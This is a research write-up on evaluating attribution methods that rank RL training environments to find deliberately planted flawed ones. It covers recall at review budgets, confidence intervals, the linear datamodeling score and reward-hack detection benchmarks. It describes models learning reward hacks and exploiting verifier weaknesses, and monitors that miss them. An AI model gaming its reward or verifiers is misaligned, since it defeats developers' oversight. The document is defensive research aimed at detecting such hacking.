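Many studies grade a ranking with a single number that covers every possible cutoff. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen plant ranks above a randomly chosen clean environment. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each plant's position. The table shows both for three invented rankings of the 200 environments.

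| Positions of the five plants | AUROC | Average precision | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0% |
| 1, 2, 198, 199, 200 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 40% |
| 7, 8, 9, 10, 200 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 80% |

A different ranking scores best on each measure. The ranking with the best AUROC would give the team no planted environments in its first ten inspections. AUROC gives as much weight to moving a planted environment past a clean one at position 150 as at position 10, although nobody will inspect position 150. Average precision gives extra weight to the first positions, but a team that inspects all ten entries gains little from having a planted environment first instead of seventh.

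With five plants, recall at 10 can take only six values, so it misses small improvements that AUROC would show. This makes AUROC useful while someone is developing a method, though it is still a poor basis for deciding whether an audit would work.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows how much the order of checks can matter when their number is limited, though it checks groups of rollouts during training, not environments afterwards. It starts from models that already hack in about a quarter of their rollouts and penalizes the hacks that a stronger verifier catches. On LeetCode problems, checking the groups with the lowest pass rates first brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps on all three seeds. Checking groups in random order used about twice as many labels and left hacking at 36% to 52%.

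A real team may not know its budget in advance, so the tester should plot recall against every budget from 1 to 200. If the method in the worked example put its plants at positions 2, 3, 6, 9 and 57, some points on the curve would be:

| Budget | Plants found | Recall | Precision | Recall of a random order | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 40% | 2.5% | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 80% | 40% | 5% | 16 |
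| 20 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 8 |
| 60 | 5 | 100% | 8% | 30% | 3.3 |

On this curve, doubling the budget from 10 to 20 would find no more planted environments. Curves for two methods can also cross, as they did when Xiao and Aranguri traced a behavior of OLMo 2. The tester should name one main budget before running the method, to avoid later picking the budget that makes the method look best.

### How DATE-LM scores the recovery of unsafe examples

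The nearest established practice comes from supervised fine-tuning. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chat examples, trained models on the mixture, and used attribution methods to rank all the examples. Each training example's score was its average attribution score across 10 to 30 held-out unsafe examples. *DATE-LM* grades each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is close to average precision. A random ranking would get less than 0.01, because under 1% of the examples are unsafe.

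LESS, a method that compares the directions of gradients, averaged 0.70 across three sets of unsafe examples on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, with 1.00 on one set and 0.29 on another. Jiao and colleagues then added 66 to 121 safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests, and the average for LESS fell to 0.48. The score for Wildguard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). A test on environments needs similar decoys, such as a sound environment whose tasks involve editing test files.

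The choice of target mattered even more. With Pythia-1B, another small model, the score of LESS on one set fell from 1.00 to 0.002 when the targets were the trained model's own unsafe responses instead of held-out examples. Environment attribution may have the same problem, because its natural target is a transcript of what the model did.

DATE-LM also tests whether removing the top-ranked examples makes a model safer. On Llama-3.1-8B, a simple comparison of activations found the unsafe examples far better than LESS did (0.99 against 0.63). But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained the model, it gave seriously unsafe answers less often after the LESS removal on all three sets. Some of this difference may be noise, because on one set the model retrained after the LESS removal gave fewer unsafe answers than a model that had never seen the unsafe examples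 (22.7% against 32.0%).

DATE-LM uses a budget for another task, tracing false facts to the training examples that taught them. It reports recall among the top 50 examples and mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the position of the first correct example. On Llama-3.1-8B, LESS had the best mean reciprocal rank (0.99) but a recall of only 0.49, compared with 0.63 for plain gradient similarity. LESS nearly always ranked a correct example first but left about half of the correct examples outside the top 50, so a tester who counts only the first hit would overrate it.

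### What four out of five can establish

The method in the worked example clearly did better than chance, since a random ranking would put four or more of the five plants in the top ten only about once in 63,000 attempts. But five plants are too few to estimate its recall precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for a recall of four out of five runs from 28% to 99%, and even five out of five has a lower limit of 48%. If a second method found two of the five, its interval would run from 5% to 85%, which mostly overlaps with the first.

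The interval narrows slowly as the number of plants grows. The table assumes that the method always finds 80% of them.

| Plants tested | Plants found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28%–99% |
| 10 | 8 | 44%–97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56%–94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66%–90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71%–87% |

To reach these numbers, a tester has to get most of the additional plants from additional runs. With 20 plants in one run and a budget of ten, recall could not exceed 50%. Twenty plants in 200 environments would also make the flaw much more common than the test is meant to represent.

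The table also assumes that each plant is an independent trial, which is rarely true within one run. All five plants share the same trained model, the same checkpoints and the same target. If they also share a template, the method will tend to find all of them or none. A standard correction uses ρ, the correlation between the outcomes for two plants in the same run:

$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

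With five plants and ρ = 0.5, a run gives as much information as 1.7 independent plants. The tester would then need 12 runs instead of four to match 20 independent plants.

In practice, it is simpler to treat the run as the unit of analysis. Suppose five runs with five plants each find 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 of them. Pooling the plants gives 20 out of 25, with a confidence interval of 59% to 93%. An interval based on the five separate recalls is wider, from about 37% to 100%, and better reflects the run where the method nearly failed. The tester should also plant the flaws in different environments each time, because repeating the same five plants with new seeds measures how much results vary with training randomness, but not whether the method works on other environments.

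### Ties at the cutoff

Several environments may have the same score. A language model that rates verifiers from 1 to 10 will produce many ties among 200 environments, and gradient methods give zero to every environment whose rollouts always earned equal rewards. If a tie falls at the cutoff, the number of plants found depends on how the software breaks it. Many sorting programs keep tied items in their original order, so plants added at the top of the file would rank ahead of the environments they tie with.

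The fair solution is to average the result over all ways of breaking the tie. If s places remain in the budget and n environments are tied for them, g of which are plants, the method gets credit for s × g/n plants from the tie. Suppose there are five plants in total, the first seven places contain three of them, and 12 environments, including one plant, tie for the last three places. The credit is 3 + 3 × 1/12 = 3.25 plants, or a recall of 65%. An arbitrary tie-break would give either 60% or 80%.

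Nautiyal used this kind of fractional credit because every rollout in a training step had the same score. The budget equaled the number of rewarded rollouts, so precision and recall were equal. On one seed, a standard gradient method reached 0.40, against 0.09 for chance (a lift of 4.3), and ranking by gradient size alone did about as well. Because of the ties, no method could have exceeded 0.58.

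### Budgets in hours

Measuring a review budget in environments works only if they take similar time to check. Rajan notes that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of them. That is about 33 minutes per task in the set, so an environment with 500 such tasks would take about 275 hours. Automated review takes less time. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs two to seven minutes and about $2 per task, so scanning 500 tasks would still cost about $1,000.

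If environments vary a lot in size, the tester can set the budget in hours, go down the ranking until the time runs out, and count the plants that the team has finished checking. With 20 hours, a team could check ten environments that take two hours each. If the first one takes 12 hours, the team has time for only four more and won't get to a plant ranked eighth. The random baseline has to follow the same rule, and it can be simulated easily by shuffling the order many times. Checking the smallest environments first is another useful baseline, since it gets through more of them and may find several plants without any attribution.

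### How sums, means and maxima favor different environments

The ten highest-ranked environments can differ depending on whether each environment's score is the sum, mean or maximum of its rollout scores. To isolate the bias from this choice, suppose no environment has any effect and every rollout score is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Rollouts in the environment | Typical size of the sum | Typical size of the mean | Expected maximum |
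|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 3.9 |

Ranking environments by the sum of their rollout scores puts large environments at both ends, while ranking by the mean puts small ones there, because a few unusual rollouts can shift the average when there are few rollouts in total. The maximum score also grows with the number of rollouts, but it depends more on how noisy the scores are. If the scores in the environment with 100 rollouts had twice the spread, its expected maximum would be 5.0, higher than that of the environment with 10,000 rollouts.

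If all the plants are large, a method that sums its scores can find them without detecting the flaw. The tester can guard against this by giving plants and clean environments the same range of sizes, and by including a baseline that ranks environments only by their number of rollouts. The tester can also score the same number of randomly drawn rollouts from each environment. Dividing each environment's mean score by its standard error also equalizes the noise, but large environments still have an advantage if their effects are real. Ignoring the length of the gradients keeps a few large ones from inflating a total. In DATE-LM, methods that ignored length generally beat those that did not, for example by 0.69 to 0.55 on Llama-3.2-1B.

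*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) trains a separate model on each source of reinforcement learning data, starting from the same base model, and compares each trained model with the base. Applying this method to 200 environments would require 200 training runs. It would also measure what each environment teaches alone, which may differ from what it adds to a mixture.

### What the reviewer misses

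A plant in the top ten helps only if the person or model inspecting it notices the flaw. If q is the chance that a reviewer recognizes the flaw in a plant that the method has put on the list, then:

$$\text{end-to-end recall} = \text{recall at the budget} \times q$$

There are no published values of q for environments that an attribution method has selected, but some related tests exist. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a benchmark from Patronus AI. It contains 517 coding transcripts, 268 of which include a reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and three software engineers checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several at once.

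Neither figure can be used as q, because this detection rate is a macro F1 score, which combines recall and precision for both the hacked and the benign transcripts. With TRACE's proportions, a model could score 45% by catching only one hack in eight with no false alarms, or by catching 95% of hacks while flagging about seven in eight benign transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it judged transcripts one at a time, but its recall was very poor.

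TRACE also differs from an audit of environments. Its models read one transcript at a time, with only a general definition of reward hacking. A reviewer of environments knows which behavior to explain, can read the verifier's code, and can compare hundreds of rollouts, which should make the job easier. But a transcript in TRACE contains the hack itself, while a flaw in a verifier may be hard to see until someone exploits it.

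Some of TRACE's findings probably carry over. Models were much better at naming hacks that tamper with tests than hacks that depend on intent, such as exploiting leaked information, so q is likely to vary with the type of planted environment. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. They did better when more of the surrounding transcripts were benign, so q may also depend on the precision of the list. The models date from late 2025, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that current research agents still could not locate hacks well enough.

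Zheng and colleagues come closer to measuring q, because their reviewers read the task files themselves. They tested whether a scanner could recover the complete chain of weaknesses that an agent had exploited. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchJack, a scanner with a fixed catalog of flaws, recovered 19% of the chains in an average pass. BenchShield, which traces how an agent could influence its reward, recovered 66%. Both ran on Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark whose twelve tasks were variants of one environment, the two scanners recovered 94% and 95%.

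If these rates applied to the worked example, recall would fall from 80% to 15% with BenchJack and 53% with BenchShield. Raising the method's own recall from 80% to 100% would add only 4 points with BenchJack, whereas switching to BenchShield would add 38. These tasks come from evaluations, not training, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a weak reviewer can miss most of the planted environments that a good ranking places within the review budget.

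Reviewers can also flag clean environments by mistake. If six of the top ten environments are clean and reviewers have a 20% false-alarm rate, the team would wrongly repair or drop about one of them. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) is a good model for reporting this, because it reports a monitor's recall on attempted exploits separately from its false alarms, and reports false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes.

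The tester also has to decide what counts as recognizing a flaw, since reviewers disagree. When Rajan had two language models review the same 169 suspicious fixes from a coding agent's training data, the first judged 60 wrong, and the second judged 56 of those and 32 others wrong. In a separate check, a model claimed 61 times that a new test would block an exploit, and running the tests showed that 30 of those claims were wrong. A stricter rule is to credit reviewers only if they name the planted flaw and demonstrate it with an exploit that runs and earns the reward. To measure q under that rule, the tester can give reviewers the method's actual top ten, without the answer key, and count the plants they expose.

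## The linear datamodeling score: predicting the effect of leaving environments out

Recall depends only on which environments rank near the top, so a method that puts all the planted environments there gets full recall even if it orders the other 195 at random. But a developer may also want to know how much hacking would remain after dropping three particular suppliers, which requires scores that predict the result of training without those suppliers' environments. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores make such predictions. The tester trains models on many different selections of environments and checks whether the scores correctly rank those models by how much they hack.

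### From subsets to a correlation

The idea comes from image classification. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small classifiers on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images. For each test photograph, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a classifier's output on that photograph using only the list of images the classifier was trained on. Each training image has a fixed weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the images in the classifier's training set. On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the classifiers' average outputs.

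Park and colleagues turned this into a test that works for any attribution method, and called the result the LDS. Applied to environments, it has four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets of the N environments, each containing the same fraction α of them.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and measure the behavior, such as the hacking rate on held-out tasks.
3. Add up the method's scores for the environments in each subset. The method computes these scores only once, from the run on the full mixture.
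4. Rank the subsets by measured behavior and by summed score, and compute the correlation between the two rankings, known as the Spearman correlation.

If τᵢ is the score of environment i and H(S) is the average hacking rate after training on subset S, then:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{H(S_1),\dots,H(S_m)\big\},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_1}\tau_i,\dots,\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\Big\}\Big)$$

Without ties, the Spearman correlation ρ depends only on the differences dⱼ between the two ranks of each subset:

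$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Suppose a method scores four environments A to D at 0.30, 0.05, 0.02 and 0, and the tester trains on every pair.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured hacking rate | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.35 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.32 | 2 | 0.36 | 3 |
| A, D | 0.30 | 3 | 0.38 | 2 |
| B, C | 0.07 | 4 | 0.03 | 5 |
| B, D | 0.05 | 5 | 0.06 | 4 |
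| C, D | 0.02 | 6 | 0.02 | 6 |

Four subsets are each off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS is 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. Because the LDS uses only ranks, the scores don't have to be in the same units as the hacking rate.

Park and colleagues compute the LDS separately for each test example and average over the test set, so they need only 100 to 500 trained models. An environment test often has a single behavior to explain, which leaves nothing to average. With 100 subsets, a method with no skill could then get an LDS of 0.2 by chance. One remedy is to measure several behaviors in the same trained models, much as Ilyas and colleagues reused one pool of classifiers for every photograph.

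### How one strong plant dominates the score

Most of the LDS of 0.886 comes from A, so it is weak evidence that the method ranks B, C and D correctly. Models trained on a pair that includes A hack at least 36% of the time, and those trained on the other pairs hack at most 6% of the time. Any method that gives A a much higher score than the rest will therefore separate the top three pairs from the bottom three. Even if it put B, C and D in random order, its LDS would average 0.77.

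The same calculation works for many subsets. Suppose that one plant decides the outcome and appears in half of them. If the ranks are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they are evenly spread and have a variance of 1/12. Subsets with the plant fill the upper half, with a mean rank of 0.75, and the others fill the lower half, with a mean of 0.25. The variance of these two means around 0.5 is 0.25², or 1/16. A method that knows only the plant puts each subset in the correct half but at a random position within it, so the two rankings have just this 1/16 in common:

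$$\mathrm{LDS} = \frac{1/16}{1/12} = 0.75$$

This assumes that the method gives the other environments small random scores. If it scores them all at exactly zero, the subsets in each half are tied, and the LDS rises to 0.87 because the predicted ranking no longer contains random variation. The zero scores contain no more information than the random ones, so a difference of 0.12 between two methods could be entirely due to ties.

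A tester should therefore also compute the LDS separately among subsets with the plant and subsets without it. If r is the average of those two values, and the plant splits the subsets cleanly in half, the overall LDS is approximately:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

So overall scores of 0.80 and 0.90 look similar but correspond to 0.2 and 0.6 within the groups. In the example with four environments, the LDS is 0.5 within each group, though a random ordering of three subsets scores at least that high half the time. If there are several planted environments, the tester can group the subsets by how many of them each subset contains.

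A method can also have a high LDS but poor recall. Suppose one of five plants adds 30 percentage points to the hacking rate and the other four add 2 points each. If a method finds only the strong plant and scores the other 199 environments at zero, its LDS is about 0.87. Its expected recall at a budget of ten is only 24%, because the four weak plants are tied with 195 clean environments for the last nine places. How serious this is depends on the audit's purpose. Repairing the strong plant would remove most of the hacking, but a team looking for everything a malicious supplier contributed would miss most of the plants.

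Benchmarks on ordinary supervised training show the same divergence. Deng and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on LDS and on finding wrong labels. On neural networks, two of the methods were better than chance at finding wrong labels but no better than chance on LDS. These were Arnoldi, a fast version of influence functions, and representer point selection, which writes a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples. A method that compares only the directions of gradients was better than chance on LDS but not at finding wrong labels.

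Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, found a milder case with their own method, SOURCE, which approximates how an example's effect carries forward through later training. SOURCE did not have the best LDS on CIFAR-10. But when they removed the images each method ranked highest for a test photograph and retrained, SOURCE's choices were the most effective at making the classifier get that photograph wrong.

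*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why TRAK can predict poorly and still detect well. It analyzes the method's three approximations for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Replacing the network with a linear model introduces substantial error, but the resulting scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy even that separation. A method with a low LDS may therefore still find plants, particularly if the plants have large effects.

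Park and colleagues prefer LDS to tests such as finding wrong labels because results on those tests may depend too much on the details of the task. The same objection applies to planted environments, which is a good reason to report LDS alongside recall. Neither measure can replace the other, because either can be high while the other is low.

### How many environments to leave out

The fraction α affects the LDS even if the method's scores stay the same. If a single decisive plant appears in a share p of the subsets, a method that knows only that plant gets:

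$$\mathrm{LDS} = 3p(1-p)$$

With one plant, p equals α. A method that identifies only the plant gets an LDS of 0.75 when subsets contain half of the environments, 0.56 when they contain three quarters, and 0.27 when they contain nine tenths. LDS values from different subset sizes therefore can't be compared, and the tester should calculate this method's score at the chosen size.

Subset size matters more when plants are redundant. In the mixture of 200 environments with five plants, a random half contains at least one plant 97% of the time. If any one plant is enough to teach the hack fully, only about three of 100 models trained on such halves would fail to learn it. A method with perfect recall that scores each plant at 1 and every clean environment at 0 would then have an LDS of about 0.09, assuming the remaining differences between models are noise. With subsets of 26 environments, about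 half contain no plant, and the same scores would get an LDS of about 0.83.

Smaller subsets are also less like the real training run. If the number of rollouts stays the same, each of 26 environments supplies nearly eight times its usual share, and the model may discover a hack it would not have found in the full mixture. It may be better to keep subsets at half the environments and include or exclude all copies of one flaw together. The flaw is then absent from half of the subsets, so the LDS measures how well the method predicts the effect of the whole group, but not the effect of each copy.

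Ilyas and colleagues trained on subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the images, because the most useful fraction varied with the setting. Bae and colleagues found that the ranking of attribution methods typically stayed the same across a range of fractions. Their training sets contained thousands of examples with no planted redundancy, so a tester with a few copied flaws can't rely on that result. The tester should try at least two subset sizes.

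### Noise from retraining, and why single removals fail

No attribution method can predict a difference in hacking that comes only from the seed. To reduce seed noise, Bae and colleagues trained several models on each of 100 subsets and averaged the results. They used 100 repeats per subset for small regression tasks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and five for language tasks. The LDS of several methods improved with more repeats, so a low LDS may reflect noisy measurements as well as bad attribution scores.

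The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If s is the standard deviation of the true differences between subsets, σ the standard deviation from one seed to the next, and R the number of repeats, then even perfect predictions have a correlation with the measured averages of only:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2/R}}$$

The table assumes that the subsets truly differ by 5 percentage points and that seeds add 20 points of noise. (The formula is for an ordinary linear correlation, but the rank correlation behaves similarly.)

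| Training runs per subset | Highest correlation a perfect method could reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

Reinforcement learning can be noisier than this. On Wong and colleagues' easier problems, 60% of runs learned the hack. If each run hacked either always or never, that alone would imply a standard deviation of 49 percentage points between runs. A planted environment with a decisive effect would still be detectable, but comparing subsets that all contain it would take many more repeats.

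Training on 100 subsets with five seeds each takes 500 runs. For the small model in *Steering RL Training*, that is about 6,000 GPU-hours, 25 times the compute needed to confirm the cause. Bae and colleagues worked with networks of at most 120 million parameters.

In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) divided credit for an image generator's properties, such as image quality or demographic diversity, among contributors who had each supplied many images. This is close to scoring whole environments. They shrank the finished model and briefly fine-tuned it on each subset of contributors' data, which avoided training a new model for every subset. The shortcut is risky for planted hacks because the finished model has already learned the hack. Fine-tuning it on clean environments would show whether it forgets the hack, but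 the tester needs to know whether a model trained without the poisoned environments would have learned it.

Attribution methods have done poorly at predicting the effect of removing a single training example, although removing one environment at a time might seem simpler and is often what a developer is considering. Bae and colleagues found that the correlation fell sharply for every method when each subset left out just one example. All nine methods that Deng and colleagues tested on neural networks were close to chance at predicting single removals.

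The arithmetic explains much of this. If effects add up and each subset contains a fraction α of N environments, the variance of the true differences between subsets is proportional to Nα(1 − α). For 200 environments, this is 50 when each subset contains half of them and about 1 when each leaves out one. To measure single removals as reliably, the tester would need about 50 times as many repeats per subset. For a training set of 50,000 images, the factor is 12,500. Single removals are therefore less hopeless for environments than for examples, but still a poor basis for comparing methods. (This doesn't affect the leave-out runs that confirm the plants, because they remove all of the plants at once and the expected change is large.)

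Attribution scores also vary randomly between training runs. A gradient method computes its scores from one run with one seed, while the LDS compares them with averages over many seeds. When Bae and colleagues averaged attribution scores from ten separately trained models, the LDS of several methods improved considerably. A method therefore gets a higher LDS for describing what this kind of training tends to produce, even if a developer cares more about the run behind one released model.

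### When effects do not add up

The third step of the LDS relies on additivity, the assumption in most attribution methods that an environment contributes the same amount whichever other environments are present. Influence functions, for example, approximate the model's response to the weights of its training examples as linear, so the effects of several examples add up.

Two plants that are each sufficient break the assumption. Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 if the respective plant is in the mixture and 0 if not, and suppose that either plant produces a hacking rate of 40%. Then:

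$$H = 40\%\times(z_1+z_2-z_1z_2)$$

The last term prevents the model from counting the hack twice, and no pair of fixed scores can reproduce that term. If all four combinations are equally common, the best additive fit adds 20 percentage points for each plant to a baseline of 10%. It predicts 10% with no plant, 30% with one and 50% with both, whereas the true rates are 0%, 40% and 40%.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fit a more flexible formula that includes such combined effects. They tested it on a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, some redundant and some useful only together, and trained a separate small transformer on each selection of groups. Fitted to the results for about 1,000 of the nearly 17 million possible selections, their formula had 89% less error than a linear datamodel. That task was built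 to have strong interactions, and the gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on factual associations. There, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on selections not used for fitting, and the flexible formula explained 67%.

Additivity also matters when a method sums its rollout scores into an environment score. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such a sum can differ from a contributor's actual effect. A method with accurate rollout scores may therefore still have a low LDS because it adds them.

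A tester can estimate how much assuming additivity limits the LDS by fitting a linear datamodel to some of the trained subsets and computing its LDS on the rest. Park and colleagues describe fitted datamodels as a kind of oracle, accurate but usually too computationally demanding. However, a mixture of 20 or 30 environments has only that many scores to estimate, so 100 subsets may be enough. If the fitted scores reach an LDS of only 0.5, an attribution method that reaches 0.45 is doing nearly as well as fixed scores can, given the interactions and the noise. If they reach 0.9, the same method has a lot of room to improve.

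### Training data that the model produces itself

Removing an example from supervised training leaves the other examples unchanged, but in online reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. Removing a rollout changes the model slightly, which changes its next rollouts, and these change the model again. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by working within a single round, which is one batch of collected experience and the updates made from it. They used PPO and scored each recorded action with a version of TracIn whose target was either the probability of a chosen action or an estimate of the agent's expected reward.

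Hu and colleagues tested their scores by removing the records with negative scores for expected reward, repeating the round from the same starting point, and measuring the agent's performance. They did not compute an LDS. On simple games and control tasks, with three seeds, removing these records mostly helped, while removing a similar number at random mostly hurt. When they filtered records throughout training, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. But removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, which they attribute to non-additive effects. These experiments are good evidence that the scores identify harmful records, but they don't show how well the scores predict the size of an effect. Hu and colleagues say that their framework lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation.

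Liu and colleagues supplied one in October 2026. Their definition, RL-LOO, starts from one use of one training sample z in one update. Remove that use, continue training with whatever new rollouts the altered model produces, and compare the final models. If θ is the final model of the original run, θ₋z the final model without that use of z, and f the target, then:

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

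Their method, RL-IF, estimates this difference without retraining. Removing z first changes the parameters by a small amount Δ, proportional to the gradient of the loss on z. RL-IF then carries that change through every later update. For update j in a later round t:

$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

The matrix A describes how an update shrinks or amplifies an existing difference between the two models, which Liu and colleagues call the optimization effect. B describes the sampling effect, which arises because the two models started the round with different parameters and so collected different rollouts. At the end, RL-IF takes the inner product of the accumulated change with the gradient of the target. TracIn uses the gradient of z without following it through later updates.

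Liu and colleagues compared the methods by LDS because the effect of a single record was too small to measure against the noise. They used Ant and HalfCheetah, two tasks in which a simulated robot learns to move, and trained for two consecutive rounds of PPO. For each task they drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, removed one subset at a time, and retrained 32 times per subset with newly collected rollouts, for a total of 3,200 retrainings for each of three seeds. The table gives the mean LDS and its standard error.

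| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| RL-IF | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

RL-IF scored higher than TracIn on both tasks, but with only three seeds the advantage is uncertain. On Ant the gap is 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.11 if the two estimates are independent. On HalfCheetah the gap is 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.05. Even the best scores are low, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranks. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise that was still present after 32 repeats.

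These results cover two rounds of training on control tasks, with individual records as the unit and a validation loss as the outcome. Liu and colleagues also applied RL-IF to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, where filtering the training data reduced toxic output faster than ordinary training did. But they did not compute an LDS for that model, and the experiment had no separate environments to rank.

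The sampling effect made almost no difference on Ant and HalfCheetah, but it may matter more for planted hacks. On FrozenLake, a small navigation game trained with a learning rate 50 times higher, Liu and colleagues compared scores directly with the results of single removals, using 256 retraining runs. The full version of RL-IF had a correlation of 0.69 with those results, compared with 0.54 for TracIn and 0.46 for RL-IF without the sampling effect. The last two correlations had standard errors of about 0.16, so the difference between them could easily be noise.

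A rare hack spreads by appearing in more and more rollouts, so a planted environment may have most of its effect many rounds after the rollouts that started the behavior. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues held the rollouts fixed and measured the effect of removing a sample over one to five rounds. TracIn's scores agreed closely with retraining after one round but not over longer periods, while RL-IF's accuracy declined slowly. An LDS test on environments also captures how removing an environment changes later rollouts, because every retrained model collects its own. If a local method such as TracIn gets a low LDS on this test, it may have estimated the effect of each update correctly but missed how those updates changed what the model tried next.

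## Ruling out gradient size, fluency and run-to-run chance

An attribution method can score well on a planted test without detecting what the model learned from the planted data. The planted data may have larger gradients than the rest, or the high score may be due to chance in a single run. Nautiyal checked for several such false successes in the October 2026 study of a planted nonsense word, and released the checks as a toolkit called BehaviorTrace. The study scored rollouts rather than environments, but most of its controls work for both.

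### One nonsense word and three training runs

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model, to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Training began with a 200-step supervised warm-up on ten examples, followed by 1,000 GRPO steps, each using four prompts with four rollouts per prompt. In the first 200 GRPO steps, a rollout that contained "QZXBT" had a 50% chance of earning a bonus of 8. The answer key was the list of rollouts that earned the bonus, about 1,500 of the 16,000 in a run.

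The study measured the behavior on 20 held-out prompts that contained "frobnitz" but did not ask for "QZXBT". By the end of training, the model gave "QZXBT" in 100%, 40% and 70% of its answers on the three seeds, although the settings were identical.

Leave-out retraining supports the bonus as a cause of the word's use. Retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the number of answers containing the word by seven, three and six out of 20 on the three seeds. Removing random rollouts instead did not change the number.

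However, these results came from a closely matched earlier setup in which the bonus was available throughout training, not just the first 200 steps. Those runs also predate Nautiyal's checks that each run had started fresh and had the right number of rollouts. The checks later identified a run that had silently resumed from an old checkpoint and mixed the records of two runs. So the leave-out results show that this kind of bonus can teach the word, but not how much the early rollouts contributed in the runs that the attribution methods were applied to.

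### Ranking by gradient size alone

In the first test, each method used gradients saved once per training step to identify the rollouts that had earned the bonus. Each method selected as many rollouts as had earned it, and the table gives the share of its selections that were correct. TracInCP is the version of TracIn that uses saved checkpoints.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
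| Gradient cosine or inner product with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style method | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size, no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Highest possible | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance. But ranking the steps by the length of their gradients, which uses no information about the behavior, did about equally well, and it did best on two of the three seeds.

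Gradient size works here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards, which gives every group with unequal rewards advantages of a similar size. Groups with equal rewards contribute nothing to the gradient, since this version had no drift penalty. The random bonus kept rewards unequal, so steps with the bonus tended to have large gradients, regardless of what the bonus was teaching. The local method of Hu and colleagues scored zero on all three seeds because it selected rollouts from late in training, after the bonus had ended.

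Researchers had met the opposite problem in supervised learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, added 150 handwritten zeros, labeled as airplanes, to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The network learned the zeros so easily that its loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. Low loss means small gradients, so standard attribution methods gave the zeros low scores. None of these methods consistently ranked zeros among the five images that most influenced how the network classified another zero.

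Hammoudeh and Lowd called this the low-loss penalty and corrected it by dividing each gradient by its own length. Applied to TracInCP, this gives a score called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), which, apart from a constant, is:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,z') = \sum_{t} \eta_t\,\frac{\langle g_t(z),\,g_t(z')\rangle}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(z')\rVert}$$

The sum runs over the saved checkpoints. Over 30 trained networks, this renormalized influence improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times, and GAS did best.

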